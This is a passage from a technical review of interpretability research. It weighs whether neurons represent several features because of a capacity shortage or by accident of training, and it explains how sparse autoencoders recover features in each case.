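Jermyn and colleagues then compared networks with ordinary and negative starting biases at different widths. The negative start produced more monosemantic neurons, but its effect on the loss depended on the width:

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
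| More than 512 | Lower |

Between 256 and 512 neurons, the result fits the capacity account. These layers were too small to hold both the polysemantic band and a separate neuron for each feature, and networks that separated features more had a higher loss. Above 512 neurons, networks that shared more had a higher loss, so a benefit from sharing can't explain why they shared. Their starting biases can explain it, as the incidental account predicts.

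The more monosemantic networks still did slightly worse at a width of 512 neurons, even though that is enough for one neuron per feature. The polysemantic band may be the reason, since a layer with 512 separate neurons and a band of 65 would need 577.

In the narrowest layers, with 16 to 128 neurons, separating features made no visible difference to the loss. This is harder to explain, because separation might be expected to raise the loss most where neurons are scarcest. Perhaps such narrow layers recover so little of the input that the arrangement of features hardly matters. Jermyn and colleagues say they hold only weakly the idea that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

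A different task gave clearer evidence that sharing can hurt performance. The input was the compressed difference between two lists of features, and the network had to output the absolute value of each difference. With 2,048 neurons, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, so the others had settled on worse solutions, a possibility Lecomte and colleagues had raised. Starting with negative biases did not reliably prevent this. The researchers also needed a higher learning rate or a slower decay of the biases, probably because the task takes longer to learn and the biases otherwise rose too far before the network had learned it.

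### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Wide layers take a lot of computation because each neuron has its own weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by fixing a random selection of weights at zero, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success by training an ordinary network and then splitting its neurons. Each part gets a different portion of the original neuron's incoming weights and a copy of its outgoing ones. The researchers remove the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same despite the extra copies, then continue training.

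In the main example, the network receives 32 inputs in eight groups of four and has to report whether any group has all four inputs on. Each group counts as one feature. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. After the researchers split each neuron in two, accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group together and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. The unsplit network received the same amount of training as the split ones.

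Kong and colleagues conclude that the small network suffered because its neurons had to share features. But eight neurons are enough for this task. An input that is on has a value between 3 and 3.5, and an input that is off has a value between 0 and 0.5. Four inputs that are all on therefore add up to at least 12, while a group with one input off adds up to at most 11. A neuron that computes

ReLU(sum of the group − 11)

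is active only when its whole group is on, so one such neuron per group solves the task without errors. The network's poor accuracy reflects what training found, not what eight neurons can represent. In this example, the result fits accidental sharing at least as well as a shortage of neurons, though the split network also had more neurons, which may simply have made it easier to train.

Random splitting may have helped less because it separates inputs that belong to the same group. If each half of a neuron receives 16 of the 32 inputs at random, about four in ten groups have no neuron connected to all four of their inputs.

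Neurons were scarcer in the experiments on images. Kong and colleagues trained classifiers with very few neurons on CIFAR-100, using image descriptions from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They also ran a control in which the parts of a split neuron could receive some of the same inputs. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Neurons before splitting | Not split | Split, inputs may overlap | Split, separate inputs |
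|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

The benefit of random splitting shrank as the layer got wider, as the capacity account predicts, and grew with the number of classes. With 25 neurons, random splitting added 0.15 percentage points when there were 40 classes and 0.93 when there were 100.

Kong and colleagues use the control to argue that the gains come from keeping the inputs separate, not from having more neurons. This holds for the wider layers, where splitting with overlapping inputs was slightly worse than not splitting. With four neurons, however, the control did as well as splitting with separate inputs, so the largest gain in the table did not require separate inputs.

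They also found that the features' total capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, increased after splitting, from 3.9 to about 7 in the tests with eight groups. But the upper limit on total capacity rises with the number of neurons, so this increase doesn't separate the effect of less sharing from the effect of the higher limit.

### Discouraging and encouraging monosemantic neurons

If sharing is useful, training a network to share more might improve it. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. In the Pythia language models, switching off a neuron for French text raised the loss on French less in larger models. But this would also happen if larger models had several neurons for French, each responding only to French.

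Their method looks for monosemantic neurons during training, using the score

(activation − average activation)² / variance.

In each batch, the method replaces the activation of the highest-scoring neuron with its average. It also reverses the gradient, so that the neuron learns to respond less strongly to the same input. This raised the language model BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. On ImageNet, three sizes of an image model gained between 0 and 0.2 percentage points, or up to 0.3 after tuning.

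The evidence that more sharing caused these gains is weak. In a test on the largest image model, a targeted neuron's score fell by an average of only 0.013% after an update, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to a very low learning rate. They also tested two simpler methods that raised the score instead of lowering it. On the two smaller image models, these methods came within 0.1 points of the untuned main method, though they helped less on GLUE. Interfering with individual neurons during training may therefore have some benefit of its own, as dropout does.

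The score also doesn't distinguish neurons with one meaning from neurons with two. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. When it fires, its score is 0.99²/(0.01 × 0.99) = 99, whether all of those inputs show cats or half show cats and half show cars. The method discourages rare, strong activations, which are not always monosemantic.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) comes to the opposite conclusion. It finds no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size. It also reports that encouraging monosemanticity while language models learned from human preferences, with a penalty on correlations between activations, made the activations more diverse and improved performance on three datasets.

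This measure has a different weakness, which is that a network can satisfy the penalty completely and still be polysemantic. In the rotated pair of features from the first section, both neurons respond to both features, yet their activations are uncorrelated if the features are independent and equally variable. Since neither measure counts the features that a neuron responds to, the two results need not conflict, and we can learn little from them about how sharing affects the loss.

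### Networks with very few connections

Another approach is to limit how many connections each neuron can have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

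When a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, it is difficult to spread a concept over many neurons. To test whether the models had become simpler, the researchers chose 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data.

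The part of the network that closes strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, then carries the type of mark to the end of the string. The second neuron stores two features with opposite signs, like an antipodal pair, but these features are closely related and the sign is easy to interpret.

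Gao and colleagues estimate that models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, sparser weights raised the loss but made the models easier to interpret.

This penalty does not measure the value of sharing neurons, because removing weights also removes computations that a network could use without sharing. Some of it comes from the method, because training left many neurons permanently inactive and current hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently.

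Comparing models with the same number of nonzero weights is more informative. Among these, wider models had a lower loss and were easier to interpret, as the capacity account would predict. This agrees with the results of Kong and colleagues. However, extra width also gives training more choice about which connections to keep, so the lower loss may not come entirely from reduced sharing.

Some neurons remained polysemantic, especially in the parts responsible for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition within groups of neurons may be better than none, or that the models may still be too narrow, with widths in the thousands, whereas sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. Training much wider models could help decide between these explanations, since a shortage of neurons should then matter less.

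*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can also be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Duplicating a shared neuron

These interventions change a whole layer or network. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues suggest a way to target a single neuron that represents two features. They would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, and add a little noise to their incoming weights. After some more training, each copy might take over one of the features. The paper does not test this.

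We can estimate what would happen in their own toy model. Suppose two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1. The model uses the same weights for reading and writing, so to keep the output unchanged we have to divide each weight by √2. The features then have these weights on the two copies:

- first feature: (0.71, 0.71)
- second feature: (−0.71, −0.71)

The noise makes each feature's weight slightly larger on one copy than on the other, and the L1 penalty then drives the smaller weight to zero. If the two features have their larger weights on different copies, they separate. If the larger weights are on the same copy, the features end up together again and the other copy becomes idle. Because their inner product is negative, the features don't interfere with each other, so both outcomes are equally likely.

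Duplication should therefore separate only about half of the pairs. Repeating it on the remaining pairs would leave about one in eight unseparated after three rounds. If the features sometimes occur together, the resulting errors would also push them apart, so the success rate should be higher.

Separation would also take time. With noise of about 1%, the difference between a feature's two weights needs a training time of about 3/λ to grow to full size. This is the same order of magnitude as the time the feature took to settle on a single neuron, so the "few more steps" Lecomte and colleagues suggest may not be enough.

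The estimate does not apply directly to the neuron for cats and cars, whose activation is positive for both. Kong and colleagues split neurons that have a ReLU, so their experiments are closer to ordinary networks in this respect. But they gave the parts of each neuron different inputs, which forced the parts to differ, whereas Lecomte and colleagues hope that identical copies will become different on their own.

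Even if duplicating a neuron separated its features in a trained network, this would not show why they had shared it, since an extra neuron also relieves a shortage. A better test would remove an idle neuron for every copy added, keeping the total the same. If the sharing was accidental, the features could then separate without raising the loss. If neurons were scarce, there would be no idle neuron to remove, and removing one in use should raise the loss.

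## What trained language and vision models show about the cause

Researchers can replace an idle neuron with a copy of a shared one only if they know which neurons are idle and which features share a neuron. Without a complete list of a trained network's features, they can't be sure of either, or of whether the features outnumber the neurons. The evidence on why features share neurons in these networks is therefore indirect, and it can be hard to show that they share neurons at all.

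### Deciding which neurons are shared

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

This layer has 2,048 neurons, and the standard network sorts images into 1,000 classes, including lipstick, wild boar and toy terrier. If the classes were the only features, there would be about two neurons per class. But the layer may also represent textures, backgrounds and parts of objects, which could easily bring the number of features above 2,048. The class directions might also be at right angles to one another but rotated relative to the neurons' axes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number*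 favours rotation as the explanation, but a list of images that activate a neuron is consistent with all of these possibilities.

Such lists can mislead in other ways. Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something far more complex. They suggest distinguishing directions whose meaning is consistent within one dataset from those whose meaning is consistent everywhere. A researcher who uses only one dataset may therefore count a neuron as monosemantic when other texts would reveal further meanings.

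Shi and colleagues note that Bolukbasi and colleagues found random directions looked coherent about as often as neurons, but that work studied BERT's final layer. The layer's output is part of the residual stream, where little distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. Even so, the finding means we cannot conclude from two coherent themes among a neuron's top examples that the network assigned two features to that neuron.

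Researchers can also automatically score how polysemantic a neuron is. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a method that takes the images that activate a neuron most, converts them to vectors with a separate vision model and sorts the vectors into two clusters. The less similar the sums of the vectors in each cluster are, the higher the neuron's polysemanticity score. Researchers can use these scores to compare thousands of neurons, but not to tell whether features share a neuron by accident or because the network lacks room.

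*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a polysemantic neuron must activate strongly for two concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour in connection with both. This excludes responses that the network never uses. The survey attributes polysemantic neurons to representational constraints and superposition, but a neuron can meet the definition whatever the cause.

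### Words with two meanings

In language models, some apparent mixing comes from words that have several meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may look as if it represents two unrelated concepts, when it actually detects the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters by comparing pairs of sentences of four kinds:

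| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money in both | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different words | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

One study used 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. For each pair of sentences, it measured how similar the activations of neurons in the multilayer perceptron blocks were at the words being compared. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the activations overlapped more when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

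To express the difference as a single number, Ait Hou and Hwa define

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same).

If word and meaning contribute separately to the overlap, as the checks suggest, the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%.

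The effect on individual neurons is smaller. Ait Hou and Hwa applied a standard polysemanticity score to their sentences. For the neurons it flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated the same neuron shared a word form. They then corrected the score to account for neurons that reliably detect a particular word. In GPT-2, this removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and from 10.4% on average across layers.

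These figures are compatible because a neuron can fire for both meanings of "bank" and also for several unrelated words. The 57% applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, so it is not the share of polysemantic neurons that are false alarms. The correction is conservative by design because it covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. Even so, about nine in ten flagged neurons kept their label.

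Some overlap between meanings is unavoidable in models such as GPT-2, which read from left to right. In "The bank was muddy", such a model processes "bank" before it reaches "muddy", the word that shows which kind of bank is meant, so extra neurons would not help. BERT and ELECTRA read the text on both sides of a word, and in these models R falls more steeply with depth, although it rises again in ELECTRA's last layers.

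Word forms therefore explain part of what researchers have measured as polysemanticity in language models. They can't explain why a neuron in an image classifier responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and finding them doesn't favour either compression or a byproduct of training as the explanation for the remaining neurons.

### Signs of a shortage

Gurnee and colleagues looked for evidence of superposition inside language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, it may be dedicated to that property, but if the classifier needs several, the property is probably spread across them.

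Many neurons in early layers fired for large collections of unrelated word sequences. In middle layers, some neurons appeared dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from weight statistics that the first quarter of the multilayer perceptron layers use much more superposition than the rest.

The early layers plausibly have too few neurons to give each feature its own. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. If only one pair in 10,000 is worth recognising, that is still 250,000 features, far more than the few thousand neurons in a layer. But the inference from the weights relies on toy models in which features share neurons because there are too few neurons, so it doesn't test the capacity account independently.

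As model size increased, some features gained dedicated neurons, others split into more specific features, and many stayed the same or seemed to appear at random. The capacity account allows for this, because a larger model may use its extra neurons for new features instead of separating old ones. Counting dedicated neurons at different model sizes is therefore a weak test of this account.

The clearest shortage of dimensions is at the output of a language model. The final matrix, called the output head, has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the activations to get a score for that token. If we treat the tokens as features, we know how many there are, usually more than 50,000, while m is at most a few thousand in many models.

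Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this to test whether overlap limits performance. They began with the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues and gave its features unequal frequencies, with feature i occurring in proportion to 1/iᵃ. The network's loss then depends on width in one of two ways:

- If the network stores only the most common features, the loss comes from those it drops. When a is above 1, it falls roughly as 1/mᵃ⁻¹.
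- If the network stores every feature with some overlap, the loss comes from interference. It falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, because the average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m.

For tokens in real text, a is close to 1. Dropping rare tokens would therefore give an exponent near 0, meaning that extra width would barely reduce the loss, whereas overlap would give an exponent near 1.

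Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss to

L = C/mᵇ + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The exponent b came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. The average squared overlap between rows of the output head also fell roughly as 1/m.

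The measurement of overlap is less informative than it looks. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and no arrangement of n unit vectors can have an average below

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 1.5% below the value for random directions. An average close to 1/m therefore can't show whether training arranged the tokens carefully or left them in random directions.

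The exponent has other possible explanations. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/m because many parts of a network do the same job and their independent errors average out. In the four families, wider models also tend to have more layers, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth follows a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis leaves out the intermediate layers and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the whole network's loss.

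The results still support an important premise of the capacity account, that language models represent more things than they have dimensions, at least at the output. But the output head reads from the residual stream, so the best evidence of a shortage of dimensions comes from a part of the network where it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron means. Liu and colleagues also say they did not study why language models end up with so much superposition.

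Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, tried to measure overlap across a whole network. Their measure rises when the output reacts more strongly to small changes in the input, and when changes in different parts of the input have similar effects. They trained small language models of varying depth and width. At every size from 10 million parameters up, models with less overlap had lower losses than others of the same size, and the correlation between overlap and loss was at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

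The measure combines strength with overlap, so a low value does not necessarily mean that a network separates its features well. In one toy experiment, a predictor that always gave the same average output scored zero and had a slightly lower loss than the trained network.

Sharing might also speed up training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the loss of a network that compressed 1,024 features into fewer dimensions fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, where t is training time. Without compression, the loss could fall as slowly as 1/t^0.09. However, the overlaps between features were set by a fixed random matrix, not learned. The uncompressed network also had no biases or ReLU, so the two networks differed in more than the amount of sharing.

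### Whether other models share the same features

If random starting weights decide which features share neurons, different training runs should pair different features. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Signal in the Noise* that seems to contradict this. They compared GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, language models that different organisations trained separately, and found many pairs of apparently unrelated features whose directions overlap in both models.

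They identified the features with sparse autoencoders and had a language model describe each one. A pair of features counted as shared if their directions had a cosine above 0.4, their descriptions had little in common, and the other model had a pair with descriptions similar to theirs. Two language models then checked the resulting 459,229 pairs for less obvious links, such as a common theme or a cause and its effect. At least one of them found a plausible link for only 27.7% of the pairs.

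Gong and colleagues conclude that the finding challenges theories that treat polysemanticity as an accident of training. To assess this, we would need to know how many matches to expect by chance. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, many with similar descriptions. As an invented example, suppose that each member of a pair has 50 close counterparts in the other model, which gives 2,500 possible matches. If one random pair in 1,000 has a cosine above 0.4, the chance of finding at least one match is about 92%. A large count can therefore arise even if the two models' overlaps are unrelated.

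If the models do share more pairs than chance would produce, however, those pairs may be more like "December" and "Christmas", which are related, than cats and cars, which are not. The models learned from different collections of text, but both contain a lot of ordinary English, so the same features tend to occur together in both. The capacity account predicts that features that occur together can end up with similar directions when dimensions are scarce, and a cosine above 0.4 means that two directions are similar.

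One pair that supports this reading is Beethoven and expressions of frustration or suffering. The language models found no connection between the two, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention such feelings because he went deaf. They also matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. A language model asked which pair was more closely related chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the features may therefore be weakly related in ways that their descriptions miss.

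Common data could also produce shared pairs under the incidental account. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, every feature has its own input, so all pairs are equally likely to start on the same neuron. In a language model, the inputs for two features can contain some of the same words. If two inputs have a cosine of c, a neuron with random weights responds to both with the same sign with probability

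1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

This is 1/2 for unrelated inputs but 2/3 when c is 0.5. A neuron that responds strongly to one input is then also more likely to respond strongly to the other. The starting weights are still random, but some pairs are more likely than others to share a neuron in every network trained on similar text.

If the same pairs of features shared neurons across runs, that would count against the simplest version of the incidental account, in which all pairs are equally likely, but not against a version in which the data make some pairs more likely. Different pairs in each run wouldn't rule out a shortage of neurons, since starting weights can also determine which features share when neurons are scarce.

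Retraining a network on the same data from new starting weights is a cleaner comparison, because only chance differs. In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions were similar across random starts. This suggests that the data affect those overlaps more than chance does, though the result is about class directions rather than individual neurons.

### What happens during training

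Researchers might learn more about the cause from a record of training than from the final weights. Ait Hou and Hwa cite work by Wu and colleagues (2025) that tracks how polysemanticity emerges in language models. Other researchers have tracked the opposite change, in which neurons become more specialised.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes language models that keep only the largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. This lets researchers follow the same neuron through training and from layer to layer. In a 24-layer model, one neuron gradually became selective for the word "work" in nearly all layers. But keeping only the largest activations makes neurons compete, much as an L1 penalty does, so neurons in ordinary models may develop differently.

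*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports a similar trend for the latents of sparse autoencoders in a model trained on English and Japanese. Early in training, most latents fired on tokens with no clear theme. In samples of 100 latents from each stage, the proportion that the researchers couldn't interpret fell steadily.

Both accounts predict such a trend. Neurons with random weights respond a little to almost everything, and training strengthens some responses and weakens others. Learning about the cause would require following individual pairs of features. If a pair results from the starting weights, the neuron should already respond unusually strongly to both features before training. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the neuron that ends up responding to a feature would be among the 31 with the strongest initial responses to it about 1% of the time by chance. A much higher rate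 would show that the starting weights influence where features end up.

To show that the sharing was unnecessary, researchers would have to check whether other neurons were idle when one neuron came to respond to both features. If a neuron that already responded to one feature began responding to another while other neurons stayed unused for the rest of training, a shortage of neurons would be a poor explanation.

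### Measuring how much each cause contributes

As Shi and colleagues point out, no one has measured how much capacity, rotation, redundancy and chance collisions each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. An experiment could start with a random sample of polysemantic neurons, excluding those that only detect an ambiguous word. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate each cause's share to within about five percentage points, if the researchers could classify every neuron correctly.

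For each neuron, they would measure the angle between the directions of the features that share it. They would then separate the features while keeping the total number of neurons constant, train the network further, and compare its loss with that of an unmodified copy trained for the same time. Finally, they would retrain the whole network from several random starts. The causes predict different combinations of results:

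| Cause | Do the directions overlap? | Loss after separating the features | Does the same pair return in other runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Yes | Rises | Often, if the data favour that pair |
| Chance collision | Yes | Stays the same or falls | Rarely, unless the inputs are similar |
| Rotation | No | Stays the same if later layers are linear | Rarely |
| Redundancy against dropout | Often | Rises only while dropout is on | Depends on the code |

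Separating one pair of features at a time would probably not work as a test of limited capacity. If each feature occurs with probability p = 0.001, an antipodal pair adds only 2p² = 0.000002 to the loss, and random variation between training runs would hide a difference that small. In the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions also hardly changes the loss at the best solution. Separating a few features might therefore barely change the loss even in a crowded network, so researchers would have to separate a large proportion of them at once.

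A smaller version of the experiment could use artificial text generated from a known list of features, so that researchers could vary the numbers of features and neurons independently. If neurons still responded to several features when there was well over one neuron per feature, a shortage of neurons could not be the cause, provided that the layer's input also had enough dimensions. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues did not meet this condition because their input was compressed.

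Comparing narrow and wide networks would still overstate the effect of capacity, because accidental sharing also declines with width. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train networks at several widths on both sides of m = n, with several random starts at each width.

Researchers would know the features in artificial text, but its statistics might differ from those of real language in ways that affect how features share neurons. For an ordinary language model, the list of features would have to come from a method such as a sparse autoencoder, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different lists.

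## What a sparse dictionary recovers in each case

A sparse autoencoder estimates a layer's features from its activations alone. It rebuilds each set of activations from a few directions in a large collection called a dictionary. Its latents can have one clear meaning each even when the layer's neurons have several. This can happen when the layer is in superposition, but also when features share neurons for other reasons, so clear latents alone don't show that the layer was in superposition. In one case, the autoencoder can't separate the features at all.

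### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes the m activations h of a layer and turns them into M latents:

z = ReLU(Uh + b).

Each row of the matrix U is the direction along which one latent reads the activations. The bias b can keep a latent at zero unless its reading is strong enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = Dz + c.

Column dᵢ of the matrix D is the direction that latent i adds when it is active, so it serves as an estimate of a feature direction. The vector c is a constant offset. Training minimises the average of

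‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that discourages using many latents at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower it by making zᵢ small and dᵢ long.

The penalty also makes the latents' values too low. If a latent's direction has length 1 and its correct value is f, the loss (f − z)² + λz is smallest when its actual value z is f − λ/2. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, so every input gets the same number of latents however many features it contains.

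The number of latents, M, is usually much larger than the layer's dimension, m, because under the capacity account a layer can represent more than m features. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that explain the most variance, would then return too few directions, since it returns at most m. Templeton and colleagues consider a sparse dictionary the natural tool for the same reason. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. With so many latents, many different combinations would rebuild the same activations, and the sparsity penalty favours those that use few latents.

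### More features than dimensions

Suppose that we know all n feature directions and want to recover the feature strengths f from h = Wf. When n exceeds m, there are more unknowns than equations, so many lists of strengths fit. If at most k features are present, however, a width of order

k log(n/k)

can be enough to recover them exactly, as Shi and colleagues explain in their review of results from compressed sensing. The critical width in Guo and colleagues' networks has the same form, about 265 dimensions for 50 features out of 10,000, up to a constant factor. The method chooses, among all lists of strengths that would produce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

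This works if the directions satisfy a condition such as restricted isometry, which requires ‖Wf‖² to stay close to ‖f‖² whenever f has few nonzero entries. If two different feature vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, produced the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and W would map it to zero. Restricted isometry for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries rules this out.

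Spreading the directions evenly does not guarantee that each point stands for a single combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of representing red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). If we only allow colours that use at most two of the three, each point stands for a single colour.

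A sparse autoencoder's encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU or a top-k step, so it doesn't search through lists of feature strengths. A linear map alone would need a width of roughly k² to read every combination of k features, or 2,500 for k = 50, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ReLU reduces the width needed for typical inputs. When features are on or off at random, the ReLU readout of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which has the same form as an autoencoder's encoder, needs a width of only about k log n to identify which are present.

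Shi and colleagues also report an argument for keeping the encoder this simple. The network's own layers use linear maps and simple nonlinear functions too, so the network may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate search could recover. The researchers who proposed the argument have not tested it.

In a trained network, the directions are unknown as well. If each input contains only one feature, the activations lie on n rays, and the rays are the feature directions. But if two features always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and no method can determine how to divide it. The inputs must therefore contain varied combinations of features. *Position* (2025), a paper on making autoencoders' features more consistent, lists this among the conditions for identifying a dictionary, along with conditions on the directions.

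One such condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. The spark must be greater than 2k to guarantee that every activation has only one explanation with k features. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time. The colour example allows two features at a time because their strengths can't be negative.

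Finding the right directions still doesn't determine the latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate and yet activate different latents for the same inputs. This can happen with the three directions in a plane if latents may be negative. Since w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, the first latent alone can explain the activation w₁, and so can the other two, each set to −1. The paper also proves that the latents are nearly determined if the reconstruction is good, the combinations that occur are varied enough, and an approximate form of restricted isometry holds for those combinations.

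Proofs that autoencoders can find the true directions require strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions minimise the loss as features become extremely rare, if there are at least n latents and all the directions are at least 90 degrees apart. But a space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m such directions, so the proof covers at most two features per dimension.

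*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, and proves that the method recovers the true features under certain assumptions. The proof assumes that the activations are sparse sums of features with nonnegative strengths, and that the data meet further conditions. A variant of the method also worked well on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than top-k training. Nobody knows that model's true features, however, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the method found them.

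### Features at right angles but rotated

The recovery problem is much easier for the rotated pair of features from the first section, whose activations are

h = (0.71(f₁ − f₂), 0.71(f₁ + f₂)).

Projecting onto the two feature directions returns f₁ and f₂ exactly, so two latents are enough. Similarly, m latents are enough for m orthogonal features with nonnegative strengths, whatever the rotation.

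The autoencoder has to find the right rotation, and the sparsity cost can guide it. Suppose that each feature is independently present with probability p, always at strength 1. Latents along the feature directions then have an average sum of 2p. If the latents lie along the neurons' axes instead, the sum is 1.41 whenever at least one feature is present, which gives an average of

1.41p(2 − p).

At p = 0.1, the averages are 0.20 for the feature directions and 0.27 for the neurons' axes. The feature directions have the lower average as long as p is below about 0.59.

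Principal component analysis can't find the rotation here because the variance is the same in every direction. Independent component analysis can, because it finds directions along which activations are statistically independent. Neither this method nor a sparse autoencoder needs extra latents. An autoencoder that finds clearer units than the neurons in such a layer has only undone a rotation.

### Opposite signs on one neuron

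A benign collision stores two features on one neuron with opposite signs, so that h = f₁ − f₂. An autoencoder can separate them with two latents, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), whose decoder directions are 1 and −1:

| f₁ | f₂ | h | First latent | Second latent | Rebuilt h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

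The latents are correct when only one feature is present and wrong when both are. The autoencoder still rebuilds h perfectly in every row, because the information needed to correct the latents was already missing from the activation. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has recovered the features' strengths.

This kind of sharing doesn't require more than n latents. In Lecomte and colleagues' network with 256 features and 256 neurons, the 64 or so shared neurons need two latents each and the 128 neurons with a single feature need one each, which adds up to 256. All feature directions are at least 90 degrees apart, so the geometry also satisfies the condition in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. This accidental sharing is easier for an autoencoder to handle than a crowded layer.

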